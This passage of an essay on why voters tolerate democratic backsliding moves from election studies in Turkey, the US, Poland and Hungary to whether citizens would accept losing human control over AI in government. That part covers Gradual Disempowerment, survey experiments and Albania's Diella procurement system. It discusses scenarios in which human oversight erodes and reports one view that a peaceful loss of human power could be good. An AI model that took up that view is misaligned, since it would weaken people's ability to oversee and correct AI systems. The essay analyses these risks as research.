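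The official totals can't show how much each of these contributed. As a share of registered voters, the AKP's vote fell by 2.08 points, the CHP's rose by 5.42 and abstention fell by 3.34. Switching by 2.08 percent of the electorate and backlash by 3.34 percent would produce these changes. They could also have occurred without any switching, if 2.08 percent stopped voting for the AKP and stayed home while 5.42 percent came out for the CHP. Svolik therefore combined the results from each ballot box with polls of 6,247 Istanbulites taken in the two weeks before the rerun. Respondents reported how they had voted in March and what they planned to do in June.

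| Change from March to June | People who made it | People who did the opposite | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the AKP to the CHP | 298,000 | 88,000 | 210,000 |
| From staying home to the CHP | 399,000 | 38,000 | 361,000 |
| From the AKP to staying home | 220,000 | 210,000 | 10,000 |

The other 88 percent of the electorate did the same thing in both elections. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the 210,000 net switchers added about 420,000 to the CHP's lead. People who had stayed home in March outnumbered the switchers but added somewhat less to the lead. The AKP also lost many supporters to abstention, but people who had not voted in March replaced nearly all of them.

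The AKP's vote share fell most in evenly split neighborhoods. Younger people were more likely to switch than older ones, while ethnic minorities, mainly Kurds, were more likely to stay home. Education made no clear difference to switching. Svolik's explanation is that after almost two decades of AKP government, the most educated Turks had mostly stopped supporting the party, if they ever had, so few of them were left to switch.

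Other things could have changed between March and June. Some newspapers pointed to the after-effects of a currency crisis the year before. Svolik calculates that only an economic shock equal to a 4.6 percent rise in unemployment within three months would have hurt the AKP this much, and no rise that large had occurred in its 17 years in power. People may also have learned from the narrow result in March that their votes could matter. That might explain part of the backlash, but not why people who had already voted for the AKP switched sides.

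The AKP therefore very probably lost votes because of the annulment. It is harder to say what the party's remaining supporters were thinking. Svolik concludes that Turks who vote for President Erdoğan recognize his authoritarian tendencies and vote for him despite them. As evidence, he cites a national survey that asked people to rate how democratic it would be for a president to refuse to leave office after a narrow defeat. They rated it only 2.2 out of 10.

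A figure in one of his footnotes complicates that conclusion. Only 27 percent of Istanbulites who had voted for the AKP in March reacted negatively to the annulment, compared with 73 percent of abstainers and 93 percent of İmamoğlu voters. Most AKP voters either did not see the annulment as an attack on the election or did not mind one that helped their side. Some may have been reluctant to criticize the government to a pollster. Still, biased perception predicts a large gap between how people judge a practice in general and how they judge their own party's use of it.

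The same figure is the best evidence from any of these elections that voters knowingly traded democratic principles for party or policy. About 4.2 million people voted for the AKP in March, so the 27 percent who disliked the annulment were roughly 1.1 million people. Only about 520,000 of the party's March voters switched or stayed home in June. Even if all of them had disliked the annulment, more than half of the AKP voters who disliked it must have voted for the party again.

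After the rerun, Svolik also ran a candidate-choice experiment with 712 Turks. When the AKP candidate proposed firing government employees who had not voted for the party, the AKP's share of the two-party vote fell from 55.4 to 32.2 percent. In the real election, it fell from 49.9 to 45.4 percent. Svolik describes the penalty in the experiment as about twice as large as the real one, but judging by these shares it was about five times as large. The two falls are not strictly comparable because the acts and the electorates were different. Svolik suspects people find it easier to abandon an invented AKP candidate than a real party led by Erdoğan.

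The penalty voters actually imposed on the AKP is probably close to the largest they will impose, as Svolik acknowledges. Few leaders who weaken democracy are this easy to punish. The AKP had openly challenged an election result, and voters could respond seven weeks later, in a race that didn't decide who governed the country.

### Republicans who denied the 2020 result

In the 2022 American midterms, dozens of Republican candidates claimed that Donald Trump had really won the 2020 election. *Election-Denying Republican Candidates Underperformed in the 2022 Midterms* (Malzahn and Hall, 2024) compares them with other Republicans in races for governor, senator, attorney general and secretary of state. In 20 states, both kinds of Republican were on the same ballot, which makes for a good comparison because they faced the same state party loyalties and national mood.

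Candidates who denied the 2020 result did 3.2 percentage points worse than other Republicans in their state. The estimate ranges from 2.0 to 4.5 points, depending on who counts as a denier and how the researchers adjust for each state's party loyalties. An earlier version of the paper estimated the gap at 2.3 points. Either gap is large enough to matter in a close state. In 20 of the statewide races, the winner received less than 53 percent of the two-party vote.

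Malzahn and Hall warn that the gap is not the effect of denying the result. The deniers may have been less experienced, more extreme or less likable than their colleagues, and might have lost votes anyway. The comparison could also understate the damage, since it cannot detect any votes the whole party lost because of the deniers.

In races for the US House, they found no gap. They suggest that many House districts are so partisan that denial put off few of the people whose votes a Republican needed. House members also don't run elections, whereas a secretary of state who rejects accurate results can cause a crisis. Split Ticket's *The Electoral Impact of Election Denial* (2023) found that deniers running for secretary of state did especially badly, finishing an average of 7 points behind expectations in five closely fought states.

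If voters punished election denial most in candidates who would have overseen the vote count, they were paying more attention to democracy than people usually assume. But none of the deniers running for secretary of state already held the office, and voters may have known little about them except that they denied the 2020 result. Republicans also gave up little by rejecting them, since they could still support their party's candidates for other offices.

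In primaries, Republicans could reject an election denier without abandoning their party, but there is no sign that they punished deniers. Deniers did about 2 points better than their Republican rivals, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small penalty. Many Republicans who believed that Democrats had stolen the 2020 election presumably thought that these candidates were defending democracy. The results give some support to the idea that part of the electorate is really committed to fair elections, but they can't show whether the Republicans who stayed loyal disagreed with the deniers or believed them.

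### The United States in 2024 and Poland in 2023

Trump's own return to power in 2024 reveals even less about voters' motives. He had publicly tried to overturn his 2020 defeat, and he won the popular vote by about 1.5 points. CBS News' *exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) attributes his victory partly to economic issues. His voters could have included people who condemned what he did after the 2020 election but cared more about lower prices, people who believed he had really won in 2020, and people who had never given the matter much thought.

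Trump's victory in 2024 shows only that any votes he lost by rejecting the 2020 result were too few to defeat him. A Republican who had accepted that result might have won by more. In the statewide races of 2022, Republicans who accepted it generally did better than those who rejected it.

Poland's election of October 2023 looks at first like a much clearer case of punishment. After eight years in government, Law and Justice fell from about 44 percent of the vote in 2019 to about 35 percent. It still won more votes than any other party, but it lost its majority, and its opponents formed a coalition to replace it.

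Turnout, however, had risen from about 62 percent in 2019 to 74 percent in 2023. The party's share of all eligible voters hardly changed, from about 27 percent to 26. It won roughly as many votes as before and lost because its opponents gained millions. These are net figures, so some supporters may have left while others replaced them. But there is little sign here that its supporters punished it, which fits their leniency in the seven-country experiment.

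This looks more like what Svolik calls backlash. Some of the new voters may have turned out to defend the courts, and others because of abortion, inflation or a campaign that made the result seem uncertain. Poland shows that voters can remove a government that weakens democracy even if its own supporters stay with it, but not whether those supporters failed to see the damage or accepted it.

### Hungary in April 2026

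In Hungary, many of the government's own voters deserted it. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a report by the activist network D-Hub, gives the final seat count as 141 for Péter Magyar's TISZA, 52 for Viktor Orbán's Fidesz and 6 for the far-right Mi Hazánk. Keystone-SDA's *Magyar's party wins two-thirds majority* (2026) reported 138 seats for TISZA when 85 percent of polling stations had been counted. Many articles gave turnout as 77.8 percent, a figure from half an hour before the polls closed. The later figure is about 79 percent.

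The Council of Europe's observers gave TISZA 53.2 percent of the list vote, while D-Hub gives it 55.8 percent of the domestic list vote. Ballots from Hungarians abroad may account for the difference.

D-Hub puts Fidesz's vote at 36.7 percent, down from 54.1 percent in 2022, while turnout rose by 9.4 points. By the same calculation as for Poland, about 38 of every 100 eligible Hungarians voted for Fidesz in 2022 and only about 29 did in 2026, a net loss of nearly a quarter of its vote. High turnout can't explain this loss, because new voters reduce a party's share of the vote without reducing the number of people who vote for it. These figures are rough, and they don't show how many former supporters switched to TISZA and how many stayed home, but Hungary clearly had the defection that is hard to find in Poland.

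#### Whether an insider made it easier to leave

Magyar had worked inside the Fidesz camp and had been married to Judit Varga, Orbán's former justice minister. He argued that Fidesz had betrayed its voters by letting well-connected businessmen grow rich while hospitals, schools and trains deteriorated. He didn't ask those voters to apologize for voting for Orbán. When Fidesz tried to make the election about migration, LGBTQ rights and the war in Ukraine, he returned to the cost of living. His rallies featured Hungarian flags and folk songs.

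All of this should have made it easier for conservatives to defect, because those who disliked Orbán's treatment of the courts could now vote against him without helping to elect the left. Svolik interprets İmamoğlu's campaign in Istanbul similarly. İmamoğlu deliberately showed warmth toward AKP voters, and Svolik thinks this made the two candidates seem closer together and drew attention to how they differed on democracy.

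Hungary's previous election, in 2022, is a reason for caution, because the united opposition also ran a conservative, Péter Márki-Zay, against Orbán and lost badly. But his alliance included left-wing parties, so a vote for him was partly a vote for them. Magyar largely bypassed the old opposition, and several of its parties decided not to run.

Even if an insider did make the difference, his success is equally compatible with three explanations. Because his policies are similar to the government's, voters who want to defend democracy may give up less on policy by choosing him. Similar policies also attract people who don't mind what the government has done to the courts and think he would run the hospitals better. An insider can also persuade people who had never believed the accusations against the government and would dismiss them from a liberal.

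Most accounts of the campaign emphasize the government's record. In Visegrad Insight's *Political Economy of Péter Magyar's Victory* (2026), a summary of a discussion held the day after the vote, the analyst Wojciech Przybylski said polls showed that Hungarians cared mainly about domestic issues, among which he listed inflation, health care, the rule of law, public services and relations with the European Union. D-Hub also cites a 2024 scandal over a presidential pardon for a man who had helped cover up sexual abuse at a children's home. It reports that by 2025 more Hungarians expected TISZA to win than Fidesz, so unhappy Fidesz voters no longer had to assume that leaving the party was pointless.

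Przybylski's list included the rule of law, and corruption is partly an offense against democratic rules. But voters had known about corruption and problems with the rule of law for years, whereas the economy and the challenger had changed by 2026. This suggests that Hungarians' objections to undemocratic behavior, however strong, had not been enough on their own.

### The American midterms of November 2026

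Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. The Associated Press reported that they took seats in states Trump had won by double digits two years earlier, including the Senate seats in Texas and South Carolina. Before the vote, Republicans had redrawn congressional districts to their advantage, and Trump had warned that noncitizens would vote in large numbers. The available data give only limited support to the view, held by many of his opponents, that the result was a defense of democracy.

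#### How much was switching and how much was turnout

Turnout was high for a midterm. Townhall's *This Is What Happened on Tuesday* (2026) reports that 49.4 percent of eligible voters took part, just below the 2018 figure. But the polling firm J.L. Partners found that 35 percent of Trump's 2024 voters stayed home, compared with 22 percent of Kamala Harris's, according to Yeni Şafak's *Over a third of Trump's 2024 voters skipped midterms* (2026).

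That difference in turnout has a large effect. Suppose 1,000 people voted in 2024, 510 for Trump and 490 for Harris. If 35 percent of the Trump voters and 22 percent of the Harris voters stay home, 332 Trump voters and 382 Harris voters remain. Democrats then lead by 7 points without anyone changing sides.

J.L. Partners attributes 10 points of the 15-point swing to turnout and 5 to switching. Hart's *Stayed Home, Switched, Walked Away* (2026), from a Republican commentator's newsletter, divides a 14-point swing using the exit poll and a survey of 113,000 people by the research organization NORC. It attributes 7 points to Trump voters who stayed home, 5 to those who switched, and 2 to people who had not voted in 2024. The two analyses largely agree, since Hart's first and last groups both reflect turnout and add up to 9 points. Direct Message News' *Who actually stayed home in the midterms*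 (2026) cites state-level figures in which turnout accounts for about three-quarters of the Democratic gains, except in Texas.

The survey estimates all depend on people's memory of how they voted in 2024. Hart warns that some who regret voting for Trump may say they voted for Harris or didn't vote, which would make switching look rarer than it was. Some of the fall in turnout was normal, because fewer people vote in midterms than in presidential elections. The president's party also usually does worse in midterms.

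According to these analyses, 7 to 8 percent of Trump's 2024 voters switched to a Democrat, close to the 7 percent of AKP voters who switched in Istanbul. Only 2 to 3 percent of Harris's voters went the other way. In both places, a small minority of switchers, combined with large changes in who turned out, seriously hurt the party they left. Unlike the AKP, the Republicans did not make up for the supporters they lost to abstention.

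#### Why they left

Hart's figures suggest that the Trump voters who stayed home were never very attached to him. Only 54 percent of them approved of his performance, compared with 80 percent of those who voted. Their most common reasons for not voting were that they disliked the candidates, thought their vote didn't matter or had no interest in politics. In another poll that Hart cites, 19 percent of those who stayed home mentioned distrust of the system. That distrust could be a protest against undemocratic behavior, but it could equally come from believing Trump's claims that elections are rigged.

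In the exit poll, voters most often named the economy as their most important issue, followed by the state of democracy (CBS News, 2026). Those who chose democracy were mainly voting for Democrats. Republican voters most often named the economy, then immigration. In J.L. Partners' poll, a third of voters chose the economy or the cost of living, and no other issue got more than 9 percent.

A committed Democrat's concern about democracy affects the result only if it makes her more likely to vote. Such concern probably raised turnout somewhat, since Harris's voters returned to the polls at a higher rate than Trump's, but anger about prices and the war with Iran may also have contributed.

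The people who switched are better evidence, and they don't seem to have done so to defend democracy. Half of them still had a favorable view of the Republican Party. Townhall quotes the pollster Frank Luntz as saying they felt misled about lower costs.

Voters' concern about corruption is harder to classify. About nine in ten voters told CBS that government corruption was a major factor in their vote, roughly the same share as for the cost of living, and about six in ten thought Trump put his own interests above the country's. Voters who named democracy as their top issue were particularly likely to consider corruption crucial. But stealth democrats, who care little about the limits on a president's power, would also object to self-serving leaders, so it is unclear from these figures what many of these voters were defending.

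#### Whether particular candidates paid a price

Voters do not appear to have singled out the Republicans who broke democratic norms. Grossmann (2026), in *Turnout and the uniform partisan swing*, reports that Democrats gained ground nearly everywhere and that few politicians did much better or worse than their party. In Texas, Ken Paxton, who had asked the Supreme Court in 2020 to throw out four states' election results, lost the Senate race, but his fellow Republican Governor Greg Abbott also lost on the same ballot.

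A uniform swing suggests that an individual candidate had little to gain by behaving better than the rest of the party. It doesn't prove that voters were indifferent to undemocratic acts, because they may have held Trump responsible and punished every Republican for what he did.

The new district maps did not protect the Republicans either. Republicans had hoped to gain as many as nine House seats in Florida and Texas, but Democrats won some of the targeted districts. This could have happened even if no voter objected to the maps, because a party has to spread its supporters more thinly to win more districts. A 14-point swing in the margin turns a district drawn for a 10-point Republican win into a 4-point loss.

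Trump said that he would accept the results, much as Erdoğan congratulated İmamoğlu on the night of the rerun. Svolik concluded from Istanbul that the AKP might defy a bare majority but not an overwhelming one. Alaska's Senate race fits that idea. It was still undecided the morning after the vote, and the Trump administration had filed a lawsuit to block certification if the Republican incumbent, Dan Sullivan, lost, on the grounds that a second Dan Sullivan was on the ballot. So voters who turn out because of high prices may still protect an election by making the result too lopsided to dispute.

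The midterm results do not show which explanation is right. They fit the view that citizens judge a government by what it delivers better than the view that voters revolted over democratic principles. Republicans who voted as before may have seen no violation, or may have seen one and wanted their party to keep Congress.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Better counts of who switched and who stayed home would settle the argument about turnout, but they wouldn't settle why voters did either. State voter files will soon show which Americans voted in November 2026, but not whom they voted for or what the people who stayed home thought of the new maps.

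Researchers could use ballot-level records, which some American counties publish without names, to count how many people voted for Abbott but not for Paxton. If many did, and Texans had not been similarly reluctant to support other weak candidates, that would suggest voters penalized Paxton for something specific to him. He had other scandals, though, so researchers would still need to ask voters which one had put them off.

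The most useful evidence would come from asking the same voters what they think of annulling elections in general, what they think of a real annulment, and how they voted afterwards. Svolik had most of this data for Istanbul, but the general ratings and the reactions to the annulment came from different surveys. If the same people had answered all the questions, he could have counted how many AKP voters condemned the practice but excused their own party, and how many condemned their party but voted for it anyway.

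Researchers could still test whether a challenger from inside Fidesz made it easier for Hungarian voters to abandon the party. They could show people who voted for Fidesz in 2022 a hypothetical challenger to Orbán, and randomly vary whether he came from Fidesz or the old opposition, how close his policies were to Orbán's, and whether Orbán's government had recently taken control of a court. If these voters preferred the insider by the same amount with or without the takeover, his background would be an ordinary electoral advantage. If the takeover reduced their support for Orbán more when the challenger was an insider, his background would have made it easier for them to act on an objection. Asking them how democratic the takeover was would show whether his background also changed how they judged it.

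## Whether people would give up human control of AI for convenience or favoured outcomes

Hungarians kept Orbán in power for sixteen years and removed him once hospitals, trains and prices had become bad enough. People may find it harder to object to an institution becoming less answerable to them if its services are improving. For example, a city's building office might first use an AI system to check that applications are complete, then to draft decisions for officials to sign, and a few years later to decide alone. Applicants who used to wait six weeks hear back the same day, most get their permits, and hardly anyone complains. The officials who knew how to judge an application retire, and the city does not replace them. If the system then starts wrongly refusing permits, nobody in the office can explain why, and the city can't switch it off without closing the office.

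The worry is that institutions will hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better, and that citizens who like the results won't object until it is too late. This would happen only if institutions had strong reasons to hand over decisions and people accepted the loss of control. There is much less evidence on whether people would accept it than there is argument about institutions' reasons.

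### Assistance, appeals and decisions nobody can undo

Someone who "accepts AI" in government might be accepting any of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | In the building office | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI assists an official | The system summarizes the file and an official decides | Question the official, who can explain and change the decision |
| AI decides, with an appeal | The system refuses a permit, and the applicant can ask an official to look again | Get the decision overruled, if the official knows enough to judge it |
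| AI decides, and nobody can undo it | The system orders the demolition of a building, and a contractor knocks it down that day | Complain afterwards |

These arrangements can be hard to tell apart. An official who signs every draft without reading it is only assisting the system, whatever his formal role. An appeal protects people only as long as someone can still judge the case without the system's help.

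An appeal cannot always undo a decision. A defendant wrongly jailed for three months because of a bail decision does not get the months back when a court overrules it. Even if people can appeal every decision an AI system makes, a city may be unable to withdraw the system because it no longer employs anyone who can do the work. People who welcome AI assistance have not agreed to irreversible decisions or to a system the city cannot withdraw, and a survey with questions only about "AI in government" cannot show how far their approval goes.

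### Why states might stop needing their citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of how people could lose control in this way. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests reasonably well mainly because they can't run without people. If AI replaces people in most roles, that reason disappears, even if no AI system tries to seize power and each one does what its owners ask.

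Citizens influence a state by voting and protesting, and also because the state depends on their taxes, their work and their willingness to obey most laws without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections. They point out that governments extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. They also cite "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. These states tax their citizens little and can keep the army and the elite loyal by sharing out the money, so they can ignore everyone else.

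AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens. If AI systems produce most of a country's income, the government can tax the profits of their owners and has less reason to educate its people. A government with automated police and soldiers no longer has to worry that human ones will refuse an order, and better surveillance could help it stop a protest before it starts. If AI systems draft and interpret the laws, people may need another AI system to find out what their rights are.

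Governments would have ordinary reasons to take each of these steps. A state that keeps people in charge of defense or economic planning might fall behind a rival that doesn't. AI systems work around the clock, apply rules consistently and may eventually cost less than officials. As long as their owners control them, they don't take bribes or build their own following.

In the milder version of the scenario, Kulveit and colleagues expect less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient public services, which might please citizens. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Oversight boards would still meet, though they might need AI to understand what they were overseeing. By the time people wanted their influence back, the state would need their cooperation less and could refuse them at less risk.

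The comparison with oil states supports only part of this argument. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so oil wealth does not always lead a government to ignore its citizens. But Norway's government still depends on its people as workers, officials and soldiers, and AI could replace them in those roles too.

### Whether people would notice and resist

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might be unable to stop their loss of control even if they saw it happening, because the economy, the state and culture put pressure on one another. Voters might ask the state to protect human jobs, for example, but companies that profit from AI could use their money to influence both the state and public opinion. Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income could also backfire, because people would become dependent on the government just as it stopped depending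 on them.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that it shows society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas technological change has usually provoked organized resistance, political conflict and changes of direction. He also argues that people react as much to what they believe a technology is doing as to its actual effects. A rumor that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, people who come to see AI in government as a threat might turn against it, even if it still issues their permits on time.

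Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who explain why they expect resistance to fail and propose ways to strengthen human control. But he is right that they give resistance very little chance of slowing the process. His historical examples illustrate what could happen but not how likely it is. The disagreement is partly factual, since it depends on how many people would object to losing control over a service that works well.

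When Kulveit (2025) posted *Gradual Disempowerment* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett replied that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. He wrote that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and that few people regret that the Industrial Revolution weakened the aristocracy.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, treated the same example as a warning in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He said that England's aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. If they couldn't protect their position, ordinary citizens with much less power might not be able to either. The aristocrats also lost power to other human beings, many of whom had been worse off. Barnett's comparison leaves out this difference, which matters to most people.

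### Four reasons a citizen might not object

Each explanation of why voters keep undemocratic leaders suggests a different reason why people might let human control over AI weaken.

If people knowingly trade human control of AI for convenience or favored outcomes, they will see that a quicker permit comes without a right to human review, dislike losing that right, and take the permit anyway. They should be more willing to give up the right when the wait is long or when the system makes decisions they favor, such as rejecting more asylum claims if they want less immigration.

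If loyalty biases perception, people who like a system's decisions will sincerely believe that it is under proper control. For example, people who oppose granting asylum would believe this of a system that rejected asylum claims, but would call the same system unaccountable if it approved them.

People who care mainly about results won't mind who decides as long as the service works. Stealth democrats, who want government to run quietly and unselfishly, would also want nobody to profit from the arrangement, and a machine may seem to have nothing to gain. A chapter by Bertsou and colleagues in the handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares AI with government by experts. Both promise efficient decisions based on evidence, but AI can make decisions harder to understand and question, and make it harder to hold anyone accountable for them.

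If people are more committed to human control than they seem, many will dislike losing it but have no good way to act on that dislike. An applicant who needs a permit, for example, can't go to another city's building office, so her use of the AI system doesn't show that she approves of it.

### What human review is worth to one applicant

A simple calculation shows why people might give up review more readily as AI improves. Suppose the building office offers a same-day decision to applicants who waive their right to have an official check it. The value of that right to an applicant is

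p × r × L + h

Here p is the chance that the system wrongly refuses her, r is the chance that an official would correct the mistake, and L is her loss if the mistake stands. The last term, h, is the amount she would pay to have a person answer for the decision even if the system never made mistakes.

Let p be 5 percent, r be one half and L be €2,000. The right is then worth €50 plus h. If a same-day answer is worth €80 to her, she will waive the right unless h is more than €30. If a better system cuts mistaken refusals to 1 percent, the right is worth only €10 plus h, and she will keep it only if h is more than €70. She therefore loses less by giving up human control when the system is more accurate, even if her opinion of human control has not changed.

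The size of h matters because, if it is close to zero, people want human review only to catch mistakes and will want it less as AI improves. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) studies this question in a recruitment experiment modelled on candidate-choice studies. Researchers can measure h by varying a system's error rate separately from the right to appeal, then checking whether people still value an appeal when the system makes almost no errors. Results for job applicants might not apply to people dealing with a government, since rejected applicants can try another employer.

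People who get a favorable decision have little reason left to care about human control. Suppose 100 people apply to a city for permits, and an AI system approves 90 and refuses 10, 5 of them wrongly. The 90 have no need to appeal their own cases. A satisfaction survey of the applicants would find that most were happy with the system and few missed the official. The survey would leave out the neighbors of a nightclub that should not have got its permit, who might feel differently.

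People may also sell the right for too little, because an appeal often helps strangers. If one software fault would wrongly refuse 500 applicants, the first successful appeal could be worth €2,000 to the person who made it and €1 million to all 500 together. An applicant deciding whether to waive her right has reason to count only her own €2,000. Every applicant could therefore sensibly waive the right, leaving nobody to check the system.

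### What experiments have found

The experiment that comes closest to the worry about public institutions is *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). It asked people about AI in tax administration, in approving welfare benefits and in assessing risk for bail decisions. Some respondents read only about the benefits of using AI. Others read the same text with one extra paragraph about a drawback:

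| Extra paragraph | What it described | Kind of control at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Assessability | AI's lack of transparency, including how it reaches decisions and concerns about data privacy | Understanding a decision |
| Contestability | People may not be able to fully challenge what the AI decides | Correcting or overruling a decision |
| Dependency | The state may come to rely on AI too much and lose its own ability to do the work | Withdrawing the system |

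The researchers then measured people's sense of control, their trust in government and their willingness to delegate these tasks to AI. Reading about efficiency could raise trust, while reading about dependency or decisions that are hard to contest lowered people's sense of control.

This somewhat supports the view that people accept AI in government partly because they have not thought about what they would lose. If they had already taken the drawbacks into account, reading a paragraph about them should have made little difference. But almost any text about a drawback will make people more negative for the few minutes it takes to finish a survey. A city that wanted to introduce such a system would probably describe only the benefits.

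The experiment can't show how much convenience it would take for people to consent, because the researchers added a drawback without changing the description of the benefits. Respondents also had no tax bill or benefit claim at stake, so they could give opinions about government without consequences for themselves, as people do when they tell a pollster whether they support democracy.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries that made people weigh competing aims for AI regulation. Respondents judged hypothetical proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether public bodies or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People generally preferred safety to innovation, public rules to self-regulation by companies, and international rules to national ones, but the strength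 of these preferences varied by country and policy area.

These results count against the idea that people don't care who controls AI. They are weaker evidence about what people would give up, because "innovation" is a distant benefit and few respondents could have pictured what they personally would lose by putting safety first. Someone can favor strict safety rules and still decline a human review when her benefit payment is late. The experiment was also about how governments should regulate AI, and people might apply a different standard to AI that governments use themselves.

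Neither experiment tested whether people would give up human review of their own cases for a faster, cheaper or more favorable decision. Nor did either compare AI decisions that can be appealed with ones that nobody can undo. The experiments therefore can't show whether people would still object to AI decisions if human review meant a long wait, or whether people who accept AI decisions they can appeal would refuse irreversible ones.

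A favorable outcome could have a large effect if people judge AI systems as they judge politicians. Krishnarajan's respondents were far more forgiving of a senator's violation when it served a policy they favored. But people may be less attached to a permit system than to a party's policies, so the effect might be much smaller.

A city could test whether people would give up human control for convenience by offering everyone who applies for a low-stakes permit a choice between an official's decision and a faster AI decision. It would randomly vary how much time the AI saves and whether applicants can appeal its decision. If half of the applicants accept an AI decision with an appeal but only a fifth accept one without, the appeal matters to many of them. The city could also ask applicants whether it should keep the appeal for others, asking a random half before they learn their result and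 the rest afterwards. If, among applicants who get their permit, support is lower in the group asked afterwards, the favorable outcome has reduced it. The city should not run such a trial with irreversible decisions, so researchers would have to study those with hypothetical choices.

### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would manage and award all public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for government contracts. Diella had started earlier that year as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain official documents. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama promised tenders "100 percent" free of corruption, and the government gave no details of how people would oversee the system.

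He recommended it in terms that would appeal to a stealth democrat. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* quotes him as saying that Diella "never sleeps, she doesn't need to be paid, she has no personal interests". But some Albanians wrote on social media that even Diella would be corrupt in Albania, and the opposition Democratic Party called the appointment ridiculous and unconstitutional.

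A year later, Diella had not taken over the tenders. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) reports that the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network investigated and could not establish what part the system played in them. The head of the procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications.

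Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating the state agency that built and ran Diella. They suspect its officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, but no court has ruled yet. There is no sign that anyone used Diella to do this. The case still shows the weakness in Rama's argument, because the staff who run a machine with no personal interests may have their own. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, told reporters that an AI is only as reliable as the people who manage it, and that a named person should be legally responsible for its decisions.

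Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament took the question of responsibility to the Constitutional Court by challenging the presidential decrees behind the appointment. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). It held largely that it had no power to review such decrees and that the members lacked standing to bring a dispute between branches of the state. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

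The court published its reasons on 9 November. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court described Diella as a tool for processing data, not a minister, and said it has no legal personality. The court also said that institutions using AI must guarantee human oversight and be able to suspend a system if someone might have tampered with its data, and that responsibility always stays with the official or body with the legal power to decide. This formally makes Diella an assistant again, though an official could still approve whatever it recommends.

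Kokonozi (2026) reported in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that on 17 November the government presented a new model of centralized purchasing and announced that a second system, "Gjoni", would soon join Diella in public procurement. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI will analyze risks and prepare documents, and Diella will keep a file on each business so that companies no longer have to gather paperwork for every bid. Rama promised them more speed, lower costs and less bureaucracy. In an undated statement from the Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister said the target for bringing AI into procurement was the autumn of the following year.

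Albania is weak evidence on whether citizens would accept the original plan. They elected their parliament in May 2025, four months before the appointment, so they had no chance to vote on it, and no one has yet lost a tender because Diella alone decided it. The case does show that a government may announce a handover to AI without any public demand for it, much as Bartels found that Law and Justice changed Poland's courts without having campaigned on it. It also gives some support to Jedlička, since journalists, an opposition party and judges all challenged the plan, and the version Rama now describes gives people a larger role. It is less certain that their objections caused the change, since the technology may not have been ready.

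Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes Rama as saying that, contrary to what was said when the government first proposed the idea, the process will not be confined to Diella and anyone with concerns will be able to check it by hand. He expects losing bidders to go through every page at first, and hopes people will then come to believe that the winners deserved to win. If he is right, fewer bidders will ask for a manual check over time. The government would then have less reason to keep paying people who can do one, even though every bidder would still have the right to ask.

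## Where the comparison between partisan norm-breaking and AI control fails

Research on democratic backsliding is about politicians. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a review of mathematical models of backsliding, avoids the phrase "democratic erosion" because the phrase suggests a spontaneous change that nobody with a goal is driving. Human control over AI could weaken in just that way. For example, Albania's government could one day employ nobody who can check a tender by hand, without any bidder having voted for that or excused a favorite politician for doing it. Nobody has tested how far the findings about voters carry over to AI, so most of the comparison rests on inference.

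### Party loyalty and fear of the other side

Graham and Svolik's respondents counted an undemocratic position about half as heavily against a candidate from their own party. An AI system that issues building permits has no party, so people have less reason to excuse it. That alone makes them less likely to let humans lose control of it. But a leader who annuls an election also faces a rival party with money, offices and a motive to object, while a permit system usually has no such opponent. That could change if the parties took sides on AI.

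Partisans may also break rules because they fear the other side will do so first. In *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, Braley and colleagues tested whether reassurance helps. They asked American partisans seven questions about their opponents' commitment to democracy and, after each one, told them what their opponents really thought. Participants became less willing to undermine democracy and less likely to vote for undemocratic candidates. In a trial with 32,059 people, this exercise reduced anti-democratic attitudes more than any of the 24 other interventions tested, although Dias and colleagues later found such corrections ineffective.

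People have no reason to fear one another over a permit system, but institutions have rivals to fear. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose business to companies that don't. Correcting beliefs would help less here than in Braley's exercise, which worked because partisans had exaggerated the threat. A company that learns its competitors really are cutting human review has more reason to cut its own. Public opinion has less effect on institutions' fear than on voters' fear, which makes loss of human control more likely.

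### Wariness and habit

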